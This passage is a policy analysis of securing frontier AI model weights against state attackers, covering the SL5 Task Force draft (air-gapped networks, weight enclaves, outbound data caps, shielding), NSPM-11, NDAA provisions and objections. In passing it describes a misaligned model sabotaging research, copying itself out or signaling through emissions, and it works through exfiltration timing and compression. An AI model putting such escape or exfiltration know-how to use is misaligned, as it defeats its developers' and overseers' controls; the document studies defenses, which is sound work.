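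With this format, a company can work through a list of controls and still not know whether together they would stop an OC5 operation. RAND's eight separately tested layers were meant to address this problem. Version 0.1, an acknowledged partial draft, has no equivalent test. The group has since listed methods for test attacks on SL5 systems among its research projects, but until such methods exist, a company can show only that it has complied with the controls.

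### The attacker and the assets

The draft assumes an attacker in RAND's OC5 class, which means about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and state backing. They may recruit insiders, tamper with the supply chain, break in physically, hack the network, intercept stray signals or feed the AI inputs designed to compromise it.

The draft's list of things to protect is longer than RAND's. It includes "covered models", the models a developer decides need SL5. It also includes research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model, the inputs through which someone could corrupt a model, and the outputs from which someone could distill it. The draft aims to keep all of these secret, unaltered and available for use, so it addresses sabotage as well as theft.

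The draft lets each developer set its own threshold for a covered model, so it leaves the question of a trigger open, as Nevo did. A company could build everything in the standard and never designate a model as covered.

The draft's main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that at this stage a frontier model will be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it. The network design depends on this expectation because the protected network has no public connections, so staff can use a covered model but customers can't. A company that still wanted to sell access would have to offer other models from other networks. A developer that mainly uses its best model to design the next one could accept this, but one that depends on selling its best model would lose a lot of revenue. The option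 is therefore more realistic for a few internal models than for a company's whole business.

The draft also treats a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider, which might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. Version 0.1 contains no measures specific to that threat, though many of the defenses against states would also hinder such a model.

### A sealed network with smaller ones inside

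The outermost part of the design is the SL5 Network, on which the company develops, trains and internally uses its protected models. An air gap separates it from every outside network. The SL5 Network can still include other data centers and a remote office in a city such as San Francisco, connected by encrypted links. The Task Force allows this so that engineers do not have to move to an isolated site, but it makes the air gap only as secure as those links wherever they cross ground that the company does not control.

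New training data and outside software still have to get in. They stay in physically separate staging areas until they pass screening for hostile content, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

The SL5 Network contains the Weight Enclaves, which hold only the machines that need direct access to a covered model's weights. Machines need this access to train the model, run it, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) or study its internal workings. Researchers elsewhere in the network can send the model requests and receive answers through a controlled interface, but they cannot access the weights themselves.

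This split lets the company apply strict controls near the weights and looser ones elsewhere. Suppose a covered model designs an experiment and writes the code for it. No human has fully reviewed that code, so running it beside the weights would be dangerous. Under the draft, it runs on a confined machine with few privileges in the wider SL5 Network, where research can proceed quickly.

Only approved code runs inside an enclave. Staff test each program and sign it cryptographically, and the AI chips check the signature before running it. Thiergart and colleagues also want protection against approved operations that are harmless individually but could leak data when an intruder combines them.

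The rule against interactive coding in the enclave will hurt some researchers more than others. An engineer who launches a long training run can prepare and sign the program in advance. Someone studying how a model works often tries a small change, looks at the result and tries another. Under the draft, each new program would need testing and a signature. The group plans to measure how much an air gap slows researchers down. Measuring the effect of the signing rule would also be worthwhile, since much safety research needs access to a model's internals.

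### The cap on outbound data

All of these defenses might fail against an OC5 attacker. The draft's last barrier against theft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so even an intruder who controls every computer inside cannot exceed it.

A thief needs 8*W*/*B* seconds to copy out *W* bytes of weights at a limit of *B* bits per second, because a byte has eight bits. For a model with 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, the copy takes 16 million seconds (about 185 days) at 1 megabit per second and 160,000 seconds (less than two days) at 100 megabits per second.

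The standard lets each organization set the limit according to the size of its models and its view of the threat, and Thiergart and colleagues list the right threshold as an open question. RAND's 2024 benchmark gave a figure of 50 gigabytes a month, an average of about 0.15 megabits per second.

A lower cap gives more protection, but it also restricts honest users. The table shows both effects for the 2-terabyte example. The last column assumes about four bytes of plain text per token.

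| Outbound limit | Time to copy out 2 terabytes | Tokens that can leave each second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 megabits per second (RAND's monthly limit) | 40 months | About 5,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | About 31,000 |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | About 310,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | About 3.1 million |

The 1-megabit limit allows 31,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a few hundred people reading a model's answers but may be too little for automated research. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, the limit carries the output of only about 600 copies, and a developer that had automated its research would probably want many more.

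The draft suggests ways to stretch the allowance. The company can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. It can send out only a model's conclusion, without the long intermediate reasoning, or combine many results into one. It can also have the protected model write a high-level plan for an experiment and let less capable models outside carry it out. These work because a useful answer is usually much smaller than the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap depends on this, and that a company whose outputs are not much smaller than its models would need another control.

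The 185-day figure is also optimistic for the defender. Developers often store weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and a thief could do the same. A copy compressed to a quarter of its size would take about 46 days to exfiltrate and might still work well enough. A company should therefore base its cap on the smallest useful version of the model, not on the file it stores.

If an intruder could use the full allowance unnoticed, a 1-megabit-per-second cap would delay the theft by half a year at most, and a model that is dangerous to misuse may stay dangerous for longer than that. So the cap needs monitoring too, and the draft calls for an account of the bandwidth used and for searches for data hidden inside legitimate traffic. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from ordinary business computing may not cope with the volume of data that AI systems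 move. The cap makes monitoring easier because it lets only about 11 gigabytes leave in a day, and a company can record and examine all of that.

The draft's restrictions hinder training across several sites the most. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Two sites training the same model must keep exchanging gradients, the correction signals from training. A full set of gradients has roughly one number for every weight, so it's about as large as the model. At 1 megabit per second, one full exchange would take about as long as stealing the weights.

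Any data over the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. A courier who delivers 2 terabytes once a day moves as much data as a connection of 185 megabits per second running around the clock, so the problem is delay rather than volume. Training normally combines corrections many times an hour, but with a daily courier each site would work for a day before receiving the others' corrections. Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative workaround, a form of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) that synchronizes once a day by courier. They accept that distributed training "may prove infeasible" under the cap.

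Unless someone solves this problem, a developer that wants to train a frontier model at SL5 will need one site large enough for the entire run. That makes the early construction decision harder, because the developer would have to find enough power in one place and commit to it years before knowing how large its training runs will be.

### Between the sites and around them

Traffic between facilities passes through two encryption devices in a row at each connection. The devices must come from different suppliers, under the NSA's "Rule of Two". If an attacker knows of a flaw in one maker's firmware, or has planted one there, the other maker's device still protects the data. Both devices must meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic equipment. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

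Thiergart and colleagues ask for help in determining, among other things, whether two such devices are enough against a top state over a long distance. If they are not, distributed training at SL5 becomes even harder, and the remote offices are also in doubt because they depend on the same links.

The draft also says that traffic from a Weight Enclave must run through hardened, alarmed conduit when it leaves the protected building, even if it is already encrypted. Government rules for secret sites require this only for unencrypted traffic. Read literally, the draft would require such conduit all the way from a data center to an office in another state, which is impractical. The design overview applies the rule only to nearby connections, so a later version will have to clarify whether it covers longer ones.

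The buildings follow ICD 705, the intelligence directive on sites for highly classified work. Every machine on the SL5 Network, and every place where someone can access the network, must be inside a "Red Zone", whose walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles speech. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. People enter through double-doored vestibules, and guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is out, or within 15 if it is locked away. Nobody may bring in a wireless device.

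The shell's metal shielding also stops radio emissions, and separate power equipment prevents anyone from reading the computers' activity off the electricity supply. The racks that process covered models need their own shielding of 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which cuts a signal's power to one ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues want this second shield partly because an advanced model might learn to signal to the outside by varying its own machine's emissions. They list as an open question whether a weaker specification would be enough.

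These rules would reach well beyond the data center. An office where researchers use the SL5 Network would have to be a Red Zone, so engineers could stay in San Francisco but would work in sealed, windowless rooms. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers, which the draft describes as a tier for custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. A company must therefore either put most of its research staff through the most intensive vetting or have custodians accompany them all day. Neither option fits well with the group's aim of preserving the speed of AI research, and practical trials seem likely to change this part of the draft.

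The draft would let a company worried only about theft of weights and keys apply a smaller part of ICD 705 than one that also fears sabotage, theft of research ideas or an AI acting on its own. The company's chief security officer or site manager would certify the building instead of a government inspector. That avoids a long official process, but the certifier works for the company that wants the building open. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether such a certificate gives meaningful assurance. An outside assessor allowed to test the site by attacking it would be more convincing.

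### From a draft to a prototype

The standard has changed little since March 2026. *About*, a page of its web edition, dates the latest update to June 4, 2026, but the version number is still 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). *Open Questions*, from the same edition, still lists the bandwidth threshold and the security of long-distance links (SL5 Task Force).

The group has meanwhile moved from writing toward building. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a 2026 call for research fellows from an AI safety training program, describes Thiergart as chief executive of an organization called Security Level 5. Its staff planned to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier AI companies that year. Fellows would test the data center's physical security on site, study how to buy trustworthy hardware and software, and design simple custom components where no suitable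 product exists.

Job sites give a rough idea of the scale. Simplify's *Security Level 5* describes MoAT, a mock data center of 1 to 2 megawatts for testing controls before deployment. IFP's proposed zones for frontier AI would hold sites of at least 5 gigawatts, at least 2,500 times the size of MoAT. A site as small as MoAT can show whether shielded racks overheat, how long it takes to sign a program and how much work researchers get done behind an air gap, but not whether the design works in a training run with hundreds of thousands of chips. Rezi's *Recruiter at Security Level 5*, a copy of one of the group's job postings, lists an at-scale SL5 data center in 2027 as the next goal.

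If that schedule holds, the organization that wrote the standard will also build the first site meant to satisfy it. This is useful early on because the builders will quickly find out which of their rules don't work. Later, it makes independent testing more important, especially because the draft lets companies certify themselves.

Neither MATS nor the job postings name a developer that has committed to adopting SL5, and they describe the prototype as still only planned. The companies' security staff have clearly put time into the standard, but a construction contract or chip order that includes the draft's requirements would be a firmer sign of commitment, since the Task Force considers those steps urgent.

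Other groups are working on related problems. RAND's secure inference centers would only run finished models, while the Task Force wants to protect training as well. At NIST's July 2026 workshop, Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay in the same session as a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for AI data-center security. The next day, the Task Force's Luis Cosio presented AI705, an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centers, and the company SMET.ai presented a framework for protecting the computers, power and cooling of frontier sites against nation-states. A developer planning a building in 2026 could therefore choose among several partly overlapping drafts, and no regulator required it to follow any of them.

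## Partnerships through existing agencies, or binding rules

Nevo's sprint would build new federal facilities, and the Task Force is writing new specifications for private ones. The Trump administration has chosen the simpler approach of having existing agencies help AI companies that want help. A law could instead require companies to protect their models. Neither approach would need a dedicated program, but it isn't clear how either would reach SL5.

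### Help for companies that want it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, sets out the administration's policy. Most of it concerns how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, but two paragraphs of its fourth section deal with protecting advanced models and with secure places to run them.

Section 4(c) gave four officials 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. They are the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense), the secretary of energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA, who works through the agency's AI Security Center. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly experts attack a system,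 help with vetting staff, stronger physical and digital security at data centers, and technical support of the kind defense contractors get. They may also include joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone".

The case against a dedicated program is easy to reconstruct, though the memorandum does not make it. RAND concluded in 2024 that a company would probably need the national security community's help to reach SL5, and section 4(c) offers much of that help. The agencies already employ people who know how foreign intelligence services work. The AI Security Center dates from 2023 and, according to Mitch and colleagues, gives defense contractors free threat intelligence and penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break in. The president could extend this help to AI companies without waiting for Congress. Because the model stays with its developer, nobody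 has to settle who owns a model inside a government building.

Government testers can also run long tests that draw on secret intelligence, which commercial testers rarely do. Mitch and colleagues describe an eight-month assessment in which CISA's team spent nearly 200 days testing one federal agency's defenses. Commercial tests usually last two to three months. RAND's OC5 attacker may work on one target for years, so a long test with access to secret intelligence simulates that attacker much better than a typical commercial test.

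Section 4(c) is weak because it requires so little. The whole list of activities follows the words "may include", so the officials could comply by arranging regular briefings. A company can accept the intelligence reports and decline the staff vetting. The paragraph also sets no level of security for the partnerships to reach, so nobody can say when they have succeeded.

The memorandum also spreads responsibility widely. It names four officials and tells agencies to coordinate their contacts with industry "when practicable". Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that the government already had too many points of contact and that its information was sometimes of no practical use. The RAND team therefore recommended one lead agency for all dealings with AI developers.

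Willingness may also depend on matters unrelated to espionage. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with administration policy.

### Secure sites for the government's own use

Section 4(b) comes closer to Nevo's plan because it involves construction. It gave the president's science adviser and the White House budget director 90 days, until September 3, to draw up a roadmap for getting national security agencies enough computing power. The roadmap should include advanced AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" and a test range for national security uses of AI.

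These sites would serve the government. Nevo's pilot sites would let a company move its own models in during an emergency, but the memorandum does not provide for this. That omission limits how much the government sites can do to prevent theft, because a spy needs only one copy of the weights. If a company runs a model on a secure government site but keeps the same weights in an ordinary data center, a spy would steal them from the data center.

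Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies could serve federal agencies through government-approved clouds without applying all the same controls where they develop their models. This is already a practical problem. The White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, reports that eight leading AI companies agreed in May 2026 to deploy their technology on the military's classified networks.

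NSPM-11 is also limited by funding. The whole memorandum is subject to "the availability of appropriations", and section 4(b) repeats the condition for the new facilities, so agencies can spend only what Congress has given them. The cheap parts, such as a briefing or a month of testing, could start at once, but the parts most like an SL5 program, such as a data center, had to wait for money.

### What has happened since

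The clearest public sign of the partnerships came on December 8, 2026, two months after the deadline for developing them. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reported an NSA statement that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the companies' models, research and people. The agency said it was working with the companies to defend against this and to advance research useful for national security.

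The statement establishes that some collaboration exists. It names no partner company, budget or level of protection, so an outsider cannot tell whether the NSA is helping to redesign data centers or mainly passing on warnings. Some secrecy is normal in counterintelligence, and the lack of public detail does not show that little is happening. But Congress and the public can't judge whether a voluntary policy works if nobody publishes its results.

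Lotz also links to an advisory about malicious distillation by China-based AI companies, which appeared on a Defense Department website in September 2026. The advisory fits the memorandum's aims, since Section 4(c) singles out distillation, but the memorandum may not have prompted it. The advisory does not cover theft of the weights themselves.

The NSA has been more visible in testing models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, August 2026) described the agency's central role in a new voluntary testing program, though the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies. The government can use tests to identify which models most need protection, but tests do not stop anyone from copying the weights.

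The December statement also defended the agency. According to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI research into cryptography. Possible rules included requiring security clearances for sensitive work and giving the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down. Even so, a company deciding whether to let the agency into its network has to consider that the agency may also want to restrict its research.

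The dispute also illustrates why some people want SL5 ready in advance. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three frontier companies had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, and one fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal it. If a site secure against top states had existed, the government could have asked the companies to continue there. Officials might still have wanted a pause, because theft was only one of their concerns.

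### How Congress narrowed the question

The administration had used stronger language about secure sites before NSPM-11. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. The plan also asked NIST to write technical standards for such sites with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025).

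According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan said these facilities must resist attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That phrase nearly matches RAND's description of an OC5 attacker. Taken literally, the plan's standard is stricter than SL5, which requires stopping only most of such an attacker's operations. The plan applied this standard to government facilities but not to the companies' own data centers. Eleven months later, NSPM-11 called only for "appropriate" security at the new sites.

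In June 2025, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) in the House. It would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" on how to defend the most dangerous AI systems against theft by states and other well-funded attackers. The playbook would cover weights and the key insights behind a model, with particular attention to risks that ordinary computer systems do not face. The bill also called for studying whether the government should build advanced AI itself.

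Two of its required chapters bear directly on a public-private program. In the first, the NSA would identify which levels of security, if any, need "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing advanced AI. In the second, it would analyze what that involvement would look like and describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment, including rules for protecting weights, vetting staff and controlling access.

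Congress would have received a first report after 90 days and a final one after 270. The bill gave the NSA no power to regulate based on its findings, but the agency would have given an official answer to the question that Nevo, Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI had each answered independently.

The Senate version, Senator Todd Young's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), leaves out both chapters. It asks the NSA for guidance on vulnerabilities and defenses, including procedures to protect weights, and adds sabotage and the wider supply chain. Its deadlines are longer, at 180 and 365 days. The bill had not become law in the copy that AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, collected in February 2026.

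By then Congress had given the NSA a similar task in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annual defense policy law, which took effect in December 2025. Section 6601 requires the agency to develop and update guidance against the theft or sabotage of AI by foreign states, and to work with outside organizations on it. AGORA's summary of the section, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), resembles the Senate bill but doesn't mention a government-run project, so Congress seems to have kept the guidance for companies and dropped the study of what they cannot do by themselves.

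A draft of the same defense law also included a section (1621) to create a public-private cybersecurity partnership for highly capable AI systems, according to GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The president later ordered something similar in section 4(c) of NSPM-11.

Two sections of the final law go beyond guidance, but only for AI that the Defense Department uses or buys. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Section 1512 gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for its AI systems and required a report on threats and defenses by August 31, 2026.

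Section 1513 matters more for model weights. It requires a framework of physical and digital security requirements for AI that the department acquires. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that this covers the weights, the source code and the methods and data behind the model. The department must build the framework onto its existing cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors. The most capable systems get the strictest requirements, in line with those for national security systems. The part on extreme risks in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* addresses "highly capable cyber threat actors".

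The Defense Department's framework may come closer than anything else in US law to a duty to protect model weights from foreign states. If the department applies it to the developer's own systems as well as to the copy it buys, the framework will cover the weights that secure government sites leave unprotected. A company could still avoid the duty by not selling to the military.

### Making high security compulsory

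Supporters of a general legal duty think companies will otherwise stop short of high security, for the reasons Nevo and Ladish gave. A 2025 comparison of four approaches by Mitch and colleagues supports much of this view, though they did not adopt it outright. In their view, the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI will be.

| Approach | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | RAND level it would aim at |
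|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law with a regulator | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Roughly SL3 to SL4 |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that serve federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Up to SL5, for Secret and Top Secret data |
| Industry certification | Companies that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | None set |
| Voluntary collaboration | Nobody | Low | Low | None set |

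NSPM-11's partnerships belong in the last row of the table, voluntary collaboration. Mitch and colleagues rated this approach low because it improves security only in particular areas, and only at companies that choose to work with the government. Its advantage is that it puts almost no burden on industry.

The ratings are informed judgments rather than measurements. The RAND team says it studied seven US systems of security rules, but its list has eight. It also reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of them worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. There was little public data on how secure the regulated companies were, so the team could not draw firm conclusions about which approach produces the best security.

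The ratings also combine how strong the protection is with how many companies have it. The number of companies matters less for SL5 than for an ordinary security standard, since only a handful of companies train frontier models. If all of them accepted help and followed the advice, a voluntary approach could work very well. But one refusal could undo much of the benefit, because a state that wants a frontier model can steal it from the company that refused.

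The RAND study's best evidence for binding rules is the history of the American electricity grid. After a huge blackout in 1965, the industry relied on voluntary reliability standards for decades, but some companies did not fully follow them. The industry's own standards body asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Grid operators needed a law even though they had strong commercial reasons to keep the power on, and AI companies have less reason to stop a foreign intelligence service from quietly using a stolen model.

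Other cases show that a law can be weak in practice. The number of federal investigators for health-data security fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60, while breaches and complaints rose. The government went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants, and its power to enforce those rules expired in 2023. Attack methods change much faster than that guidance did, so an AI security rule that nobody updated would soon be useless against the most capable states.

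The law that Mitch and colleagues sketch is meant to avoid these failures by turning the Commerce Department's CAISI into a regulator with its own inspectors. In their example, the strictest rules apply to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Those developers would have to submit a security plan, undergo regular audits and let government teams attack their systems. They would also have to report significant security incidents within 72 hours, which probably would have required OpenAI to report its 2023 breach.

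One weakness of the sketch is its fines, which would start at $10 million for the worst violations and might grow by $5 million a day. The sketch suggests capping total fines, for example at 2 percent of annual revenue, to keep them proportionate. Ladish's rough guess was that SL5 would take a third of an AI company's budget. For a company that spends about as much as it earns, the maximum fine would be about 6 percent of that cost. Fines on this scale might get a company to fix an ordinary lapse but would not persuade it to build an SL5 site. The regulator's proposed power to stop a company from training or releasing models would be a far stronger threat.

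This approach also sets a low security target. Mitch and colleagues rate it highest for security, but the requirements in their example correspond roughly to SL3 and SL4. They suggest SL5 only for the top tier of authorization for federal use, which covers models that handle Secret and Top Secret data. A lower general target makes sense while parts of SL5 do not exist, because requiring SL5 immediately would in effect ban frontier development. With that lower target, however, even the strictest of the four approaches would not by itself protect companies against OC5 operations.

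Inspectors need written standards to check a company against, and many are missing even for levels below SL5. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures at RAND's levels 2 through 4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance, and found that several had no formal standard, including close monitoring of how software interacts with the weights and four independent security layers. The Task Force's overlay and NIST's drafts address this problem, so the technical work that proponents of SL5 want would also help a regulator.

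### Set beside a dedicated program

Compared with Nevo's sprint, the partnerships can start sooner and a law can cover more companies. Neither currently combines money, a responsible official, a completion date and a goal of reaching SL5.

| Proposal | Budget | Named owner | Deadline | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo's sprint | Tens of billions of dollars for the full site | White House coordinates; Defense or Energy leads construction | Two to three years | SL5 as an option |
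| NSPM-11, company partnerships | No sum named; depends on appropriations | Four officials jointly | October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships | None stated |
| NSPM-11, secure government sites | No sum named; depends on appropriations | Science adviser and budget director, for the roadmap | September 3, 2026, for the roadmap; none for finished sites | "Appropriate" high security |
| Law on RAND's model | Companies pay to comply | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | None proposed | Roughly SL3 to SL4 |

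Unlike Nevo's proposals, NSPM-11 is a presidential order, so officials have to act on it, even if the actions it requires are modest.

NSPM-11 and the House and Senate bills don't mention SL5 or any other RAND level. The closest official equivalent is the Action Plan's phrase about the most capable states, which applies to facilities for government use. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex and for ways to test "high-security AI systems", and either could contain a more exact target that is secret. But a secret target would be of limited use to the chip designers and builders who would have to start work years ahead, because many of them lack the clearance to read it.

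Joint research is the part of NSPM-11 that could most easily grow into an SL5 program. Mitch and colleagues recommend that government and industry build prototypes of sealed devices that hold model weights, test confidential computing on very large numbers of chips, and pilot hardware that limits how much data can leave. All three would help develop technology that companies cannot yet buy. Section 4(c) already permits such work, so the administration could begin without a new agency, but it would need money from Congress, one official responsible for the result, and a published goal of stopping the most capable states.

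## The case against a program for the highest level

Some well-informed people think the government should not adopt the goal of securing model weights against the most capable states. They argue that nobody can stop those states, that developers would never tolerate the necessary rules, that capabilities spread in ways that securing weights cannot prevent, or that an AI project rivals could not penetrate would frighten one of them into attacking it. Each argument has a reply, but some replies are much stronger than others.

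### Keeping out a top state

RAND (2024) found that its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, disagreed about details at SL3, and disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, including the top states. Others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Although these views contradict each other, both count against SL5, which would be unnecessary if SL3 were enough and ineffective if no system could hinder such an operation.

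The experts also disagreed about which measures matter most. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They also argued heatedly about capping the output of systems that hold weights. Supporters called the cap an extremely useful tool that honest users would barely notice, and critics called it both ineffective and very harmful to those users. This dispute is a problem for the SL5 Task Force, whose draft standard relies on such a cap as the last barrier against theft.

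Commenters on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, an online plan for when AI makes AI research ten times faster, had a blunter exchange in December 2024. One thought the plan neglected security and called for SL5, which the commenter took to mean that even one of China's three highest-priority cyber operations of the year would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. Another, who described a past career in formal security work, answered that fully state-proof security does not exist.

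The practitioner had at first pictured an attack that the Chinese state considered as important as its own survival, and ruled out even 80 percent protection against it. When the other commenter explained that the attacker was RAND's OC5, the practitioner still did not think anyone could expect to keep a file secure for two years while it was in use. A stored file can sit in a safe, but the weights of a working model have to be in the memory of many chips, in a building with staff, suppliers and a power connection. The practitioner added that RAND's list omits many standard spying techniques, and that documents of this kind tend to treat security as enforcing a policy, although nobody may be able to write a policy that covers everything.

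An anonymous comment is weak evidence, and neither side showed where its percentages came from. But the practitioner's view matches that of RAND's pessimists, and outsiders cannot easily check either one. In RAND's later work on protecting research techniques, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether shielding against stray signals and similar physical measures were worth the cost, while most experts from the intelligence community considered them essential. So part of the disagreement may come from what each group has seen attackers do.

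One reply is that SL5 is a weaker standard than the practitioner assumed. A system reaches it if someone could plausibly claim that it stops most top-priority operations, which requires only slightly better than even odds. A weaker standard is easier to reach but gives less protection. Suppose a site has a 60 percent chance of defeating each such operation, and two states each try once. If the attempts are independent, the site has only a 36 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6) of defeating both. At 80 percent per attempt, the chance rises to 64 percent.

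A better reply is that delaying a theft is valuable even if the theft eventually succeeds. If a theft takes two years and the developer replaces its best model every six months, the thief gets a model four generations old. In a race between countries, that is nearly as good as preventing the theft. Delay helps less against misuse, since an old model can still be dangerous, but it gives defenders two years to fix vulnerable software or prepare for new weapons.

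RAND's 2026 design for a center that only runs finished models directly addresses the problem of protecting weights while they are in use, and RAND thinks it can be built with proven technology. But its feasibility remains a matter of expert judgment until someone builds such a center and a skilled team attacks it.

AI is changing the prospects of both attackers and defenders. In RAND's July interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo named cyberattacks as the most imminent danger of the coming year and expected AI's hacking abilities to keep improving. That makes the pessimists' case stronger than it was in 2024, when RAND described an OC5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 human specialists. But Nevo also thought that AI might write world-class software on command within a year, and that much faster mathematical discovery could lead to solutions in security. SL5 requires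 trustworthy custom software and mathematically verified components, which human engineers are slow to produce. Estimates from 2024, whether optimistic or pessimistic, took little of this into account.

### Rules nobody would live under

The practitioner from the forum also argued that no company would adopt RAND's measures even if they worked, an objection that may be harder to answer than the first. In the practitioner's view, either the isolation rule or the limits on suppliers would be enough to put companies off. The practitioner described years of telling organizations that only one approach would give them the assurance they wanted. The organizations would refuse, then usually install something far weaker and call it equivalent. RAND's benchmark itself allows a few "external connections to the completely isolated network", which looked to the practitioner like the start of the same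 process.

The Task Force's draft gives this prediction some support, because it already allows encrypted links to city offices and certification by a company's own officer. With enough such concessions, a site could meet an SL5 standard and still be unable to stop an OC5 operation.

Staffing is another obstacle. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang wrote that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. They argued that removing these researchers en masse would drive talent abroad, and that preventing leaks would mean moving the remaining researchers to an isolated location. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would do the most harm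 to productivity, collaboration and culture.

Supporters of SL5 reply that they want the option of using it later. IFP's version of the sprint would develop the tools even if nobody deployed all of them immediately. A company that rejects isolation today might accept it for a model that the government considered too dangerous to keep in an ordinary data center. The alternative might be no work at all, as with the code-breaking research that the administration asked companies to pause in 2026. The rules also need not cover a whole company. MATS says the Task Force's successor organization aims for SL5 for developers' "core internal operations".

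Optionality is only a partial answer, because an option that nobody would use is worthless. The expected benefit of having SL5 ready is the chance that the need arises, multiplied by the chance that the developer then accepts the rules, multiplied by the harm avoided. Supporters mostly argue about the chance of need, but the practitioner claims that the chance of acceptance is close to zero. Trials with working researchers would provide evidence about acceptance, as would a contract in which a developer agreed in advance to move a model into the SL5 environment under stated conditions.

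### Other ways for capabilities to spread

A rival can copy much of an American model's capability without stealing its weights. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. They said it had shortened development considerably and cut the cost of training a frontier model.

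The companies gained access as customers, through the American developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hide their customers' identities, and a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and automated systems switched to another route when a developer blocked one. The agencies recommended watching for suspicious accounts and usage, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information among companies, none of which requires an air gap or a shielded building.

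A cap on outbound data would not help much either. Five billion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, come to 20 gigabytes, which is 1 percent of a 2-terabyte weight file and would fit within the 50-gigabyte monthly allowance in RAND's SL5 benchmark.

The advisory gives the agencies' conclusions with little of the underlying intelligence, and some of its dates are wrong. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The general finding of large, organized campaigns does not depend on such details. The claim that distillation is the core of six companies' development is much harder to check from outside.

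Research techniques can leak as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival two years behind in technique needs eight times as much computing power for the same result, unless it steals the missing techniques.

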